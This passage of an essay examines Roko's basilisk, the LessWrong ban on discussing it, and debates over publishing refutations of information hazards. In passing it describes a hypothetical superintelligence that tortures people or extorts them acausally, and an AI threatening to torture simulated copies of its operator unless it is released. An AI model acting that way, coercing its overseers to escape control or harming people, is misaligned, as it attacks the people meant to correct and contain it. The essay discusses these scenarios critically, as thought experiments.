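According to Singler, Yudkowsky shut down the discussion four hours after Roko's post. He wrote in his notice that the psychological damage was enough of a reason "even if all issues discussed failed to be true", and that he hoped they were false. This reason would justify closing the thread even if no AI could ever threaten anyone. But people remembered another concern from his angry comment, about giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail.

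Yudkowsky later explained that he was shocked that someone had posted an idea that, by the poster's own account, would cause future AIs to torture people who had thought of it. He compared this to Langford's story, in which villains spray the deadly image on walls, guided by a computer so that they don't see it themselves. He said he had never believed Roko's version but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked.

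Yudkowsky's public reaction to Roko was inconsistent with his ban on discussing the idea. One defender of LessWrong later argued that if a dangerous variant seemed plausible, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public, and if none did, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people about handling dangerous information.

A few months later, an anonymous editor at RationalWiki added a passage saying that LessWrong was suppressing an idea so horrible that merely knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and that the site's users believed this. Because of the ban, the users couldn't correct the passage on their own site. RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for several years, although its editors had trouble following Roko's argument and thought it was meant to promote Yudkowsky's plans for AI. The webcomic and the *Slate* article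 followed in 2014, and LessWrong dropped the ban the next year.

In the 2016 survey, only 323 of the roughly 1,590 people who said where they had read the argument had read Roko's post. Another 314 had read about it on RationalWiki, and the rest had found it elsewhere, including on Reddit and by word of mouth. The ban still attracts readers. In March 2025, IFLScience published *Roko's basilisk* under a headline that called it a banned thought experiment "You Might Regret Reading About".

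*Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki calls the affair a spectacular failure to control supposedly dangerous information, and LessWrong's editors agree that the ban backfired. Both mention the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. Bostrom gives the earlier example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

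But nobody knows what would have happened without the ban. A vengeful AI that tortures people who read about it makes a good story even without one. A commenter in the discussion *Another "LessWrongers are crazy" article* thought the basilisk might have become about as well known anyway, with fewer complaints about censorship and more mockery of the people who discussed it.

Judging censorship by the famous cases is also misleading, since people don't hear about the cases where it succeeds. Another LessWrong commenter made this point with an example from Reddit, where moderators can delete comments without telling anyone. He said an automatic filter in one large forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anybody noticed. If Yudkowsky had quietly removed Roko's post and explained himself in private, the idea might have stayed obscure.

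Quiet removal also has disadvantages. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their affairs must stay secret. Readers who can't see what a moderator has removed can't tell whether it was dangerous or just embarrassing.

### Whether experts should publish refutations

In his 2014 explanation, Yudkowsky wrote that people with expert knowledge of information hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why a particular one doesn't work, because someone might see how to repair it. He somewhat reluctantly broke this rule by giving his argument about bluffing, but he kept his other objections to himself.

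The rule makes sense if publishing a refutation has no benefits, since any chance of a successful repair then counts against it. But a refutation may also help frightened readers. Suppose it would help N people by an average of b each, and would increase the chance of a successful repair by r, which would do harm H. Publishing does more good than harm when

N × b > r × H

Yudkowsky's rule in effect sets the left side to zero, which is wrong once people are frightened. The right side could still be larger, because H might be enormous. But r is only the *extra* chance of a repair that comes from publishing the refutation, and by 2014 anyone who wanted to repair Roko's argument could already find it, along with the usual objections.

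Publishing a refutation can also do harm if it shows how to make the threat work. An expert who explains that a virus is harmless because it lacks one particular gene has told terrorists what to add. A bank can more safely explain that nobody can drill through its vault's metre of steel, because knowing this doesn't help a burglar get through. Yudkowsky's published argument is more like the bank's, since reading that people can't tell a bluff from a real threat doesn't help them to do it. His unpublished objections might be more like the explanation about the virus, but outsiders can't check.

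Keeping counterarguments secret can itself frighten people. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* says that Yudkowsky may well have further counterarguments, but also considers the possibility that he only says so to reassure people. If a doctor tells a patient that there are two more reasons she can't be ill but that it would be unsafe to explain them, she will probably go home more worried, even if the doctor is right.

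On the other hand, Raemon's experience suggests that a refutation may do little for the most anxious readers, who soon find a gap in it. It may mainly help the much larger group who worry for a minute or an hour, and who can look it up, find it convincing enough and move on.

How people write about the idea probably also matters. Bostrom points out that a vivid description can set off reactions that dry prose doesn't, and calls this an evocation hazard. A writer can leave out descriptions of torture when explaining why an AI might punish people. The writer can also leave out the warning that readers may regret going on, because it is itself frightening and makes many people want to continue.

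### The moderator's dilemma

In *worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon argues that anxious readers should stop worrying about acausal threats whether or not the threats are real. If they are real, thinking about them is dangerous, and if they aren't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time.

For someone in an anxiety loop, this is good advice. As an argument it leaves out a possibility that Raemon lists earlier in the same post, that acausal extortion is likely and people can do something practical to prevent it. If refusing to give in makes an agent a worse target, thinking could make someone safer by helping them decide to refuse. So what matters is the kind of thinking they do:

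| Kind of thinking | If acausal threats can work on people | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Imagining one threatener in great detail** | May give it a reason to threaten you | Wastes time and may frighten you |
| **Deciding in general not to give in to threats** | Makes you less worth threatening | Takes little time and may help against ordinary blackmail |
| **Going over the arguments again for reassurance** | Adds little protection and may lead you into more detail | Keeps the anxiety going |

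The middle row also shows why it matters whether a person already knows about acausal threats. Mia, who has never heard of them, would have to learn about them before she could decide how to respond to them in particular. If she might give in, learning could leave her worse off. Someone who has been afraid of the basilisk for weeks has already lost whatever protection Mia's ignorance gives her, so a firm general decision to refuse may help that person without any downside. Once they have made that decision, they have no reason to keep checking it.

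The dilemma also covers only the person doing the thinking. People who design AIs may need to understand threats so that their systems can resist them. The commenter on Raemon's post who worries about the time after advanced AI exists would point others to the problem only if they seemed likely to help solve it.

Raemon agreed that some people can usefully work on acausal trade, but doubted that someone who is currently distressed should try. Raemon compared it to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning, which isn't always a bad idea but is probably a good one only once you have stopped wanting to so badly. Another commenter argued that many important questions aren't worth an individual's time, however calm they are, because that person has no way of making progress on them.

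### The case for talking openly

Among people who have studied acausal trade mathematically, Critch is one of the most reassuring. He believes it contains no powerful information hazards that survive clear and careful reasoning. He attributes the harm people suffer to bad presentations of the subject, which concentrate on the worst deals an agent could be offered. He would rather people thought about the shared norms he expects to matter more, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or interfering with their mind.

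This is an informed opinion, but his theorems don't prove it. They show how agents that know enough about each other can reach agreements, but they don't rule out every kind of threat. His claim is also about people who reason clearly and carefully, which is hard to do when you are terrified. A commenter asked whether he had discussed the matter with other researchers before publishing, and whether the prestige of publishing might have influenced him.

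The commenter also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each publish something alone, only one has to do so for it to become public, and that will usually be the person who most underestimates the danger. Suppose five researchers know about a dangerous idea, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty researchers, it is about 88%.

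A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, has argued for openness about a related danger, that a superintelligence might threaten to cause suffering on an enormous scale. Some people avoid the subject so as not to give a future AI ideas. The user compared this to a snail worrying about giving humans the idea of slime, because a superintelligence will have read the whole internet, and threatening what people care about is an obvious tactic that humans discovered thousands of years ago. The user also thought that ordinary threats would work better, because a US president who heard a threat to torture 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would think the speaker was mad and ignore the threat.

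These are good reasons to doubt that public discussion creates an attention hazard by informing superintelligences, but they don't address the basilisk's central worry, which is about what the target knows. A superintelligence might think of acausal threats on its own and still be unable to influence people who had never heard of them. The point about ordinary threats doesn't carry over either, since an AI in another universe can't threaten the president's career.

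People might need more help than a superintelligence to see how the idea could be used. In the 2016 survey, about 22% of those who answered thought that ideas like the basilisk were socially dangerous, for example because a cult might use them. A cult leader could frighten followers with the basilisk even if no AI would ever punish them. Open discussion could give such a leader the idea, but it would also prepare potential victims. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its operator unless he releases it, saying that someone who has already heard this argument is less likely to panic.

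A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that the arguments for openness had merit but recommended keeping roughly the current level of caution, because it is much easier to publicise an idea later than to withdraw it. The commenter added that public debates may be biased towards openness, since the people who are most worried don't want to explain why publicly. They suggested first talking privately to people who disagree. The post's author replied that they had already done so and had heard nothing that changed their mind.

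The first of these reasons for caution is a weak argument against explaining the basilisk itself, which has been public since 2010 and which most people who look for it can find in seconds. Staying silent now mainly affects whether they also find a good answer. The argument is stronger when someone thinks they have discovered a new variant that avoids the known objections, because other people can't find that variant online yet. The discoverer could easily talk it over in private with a few people who know the subject.
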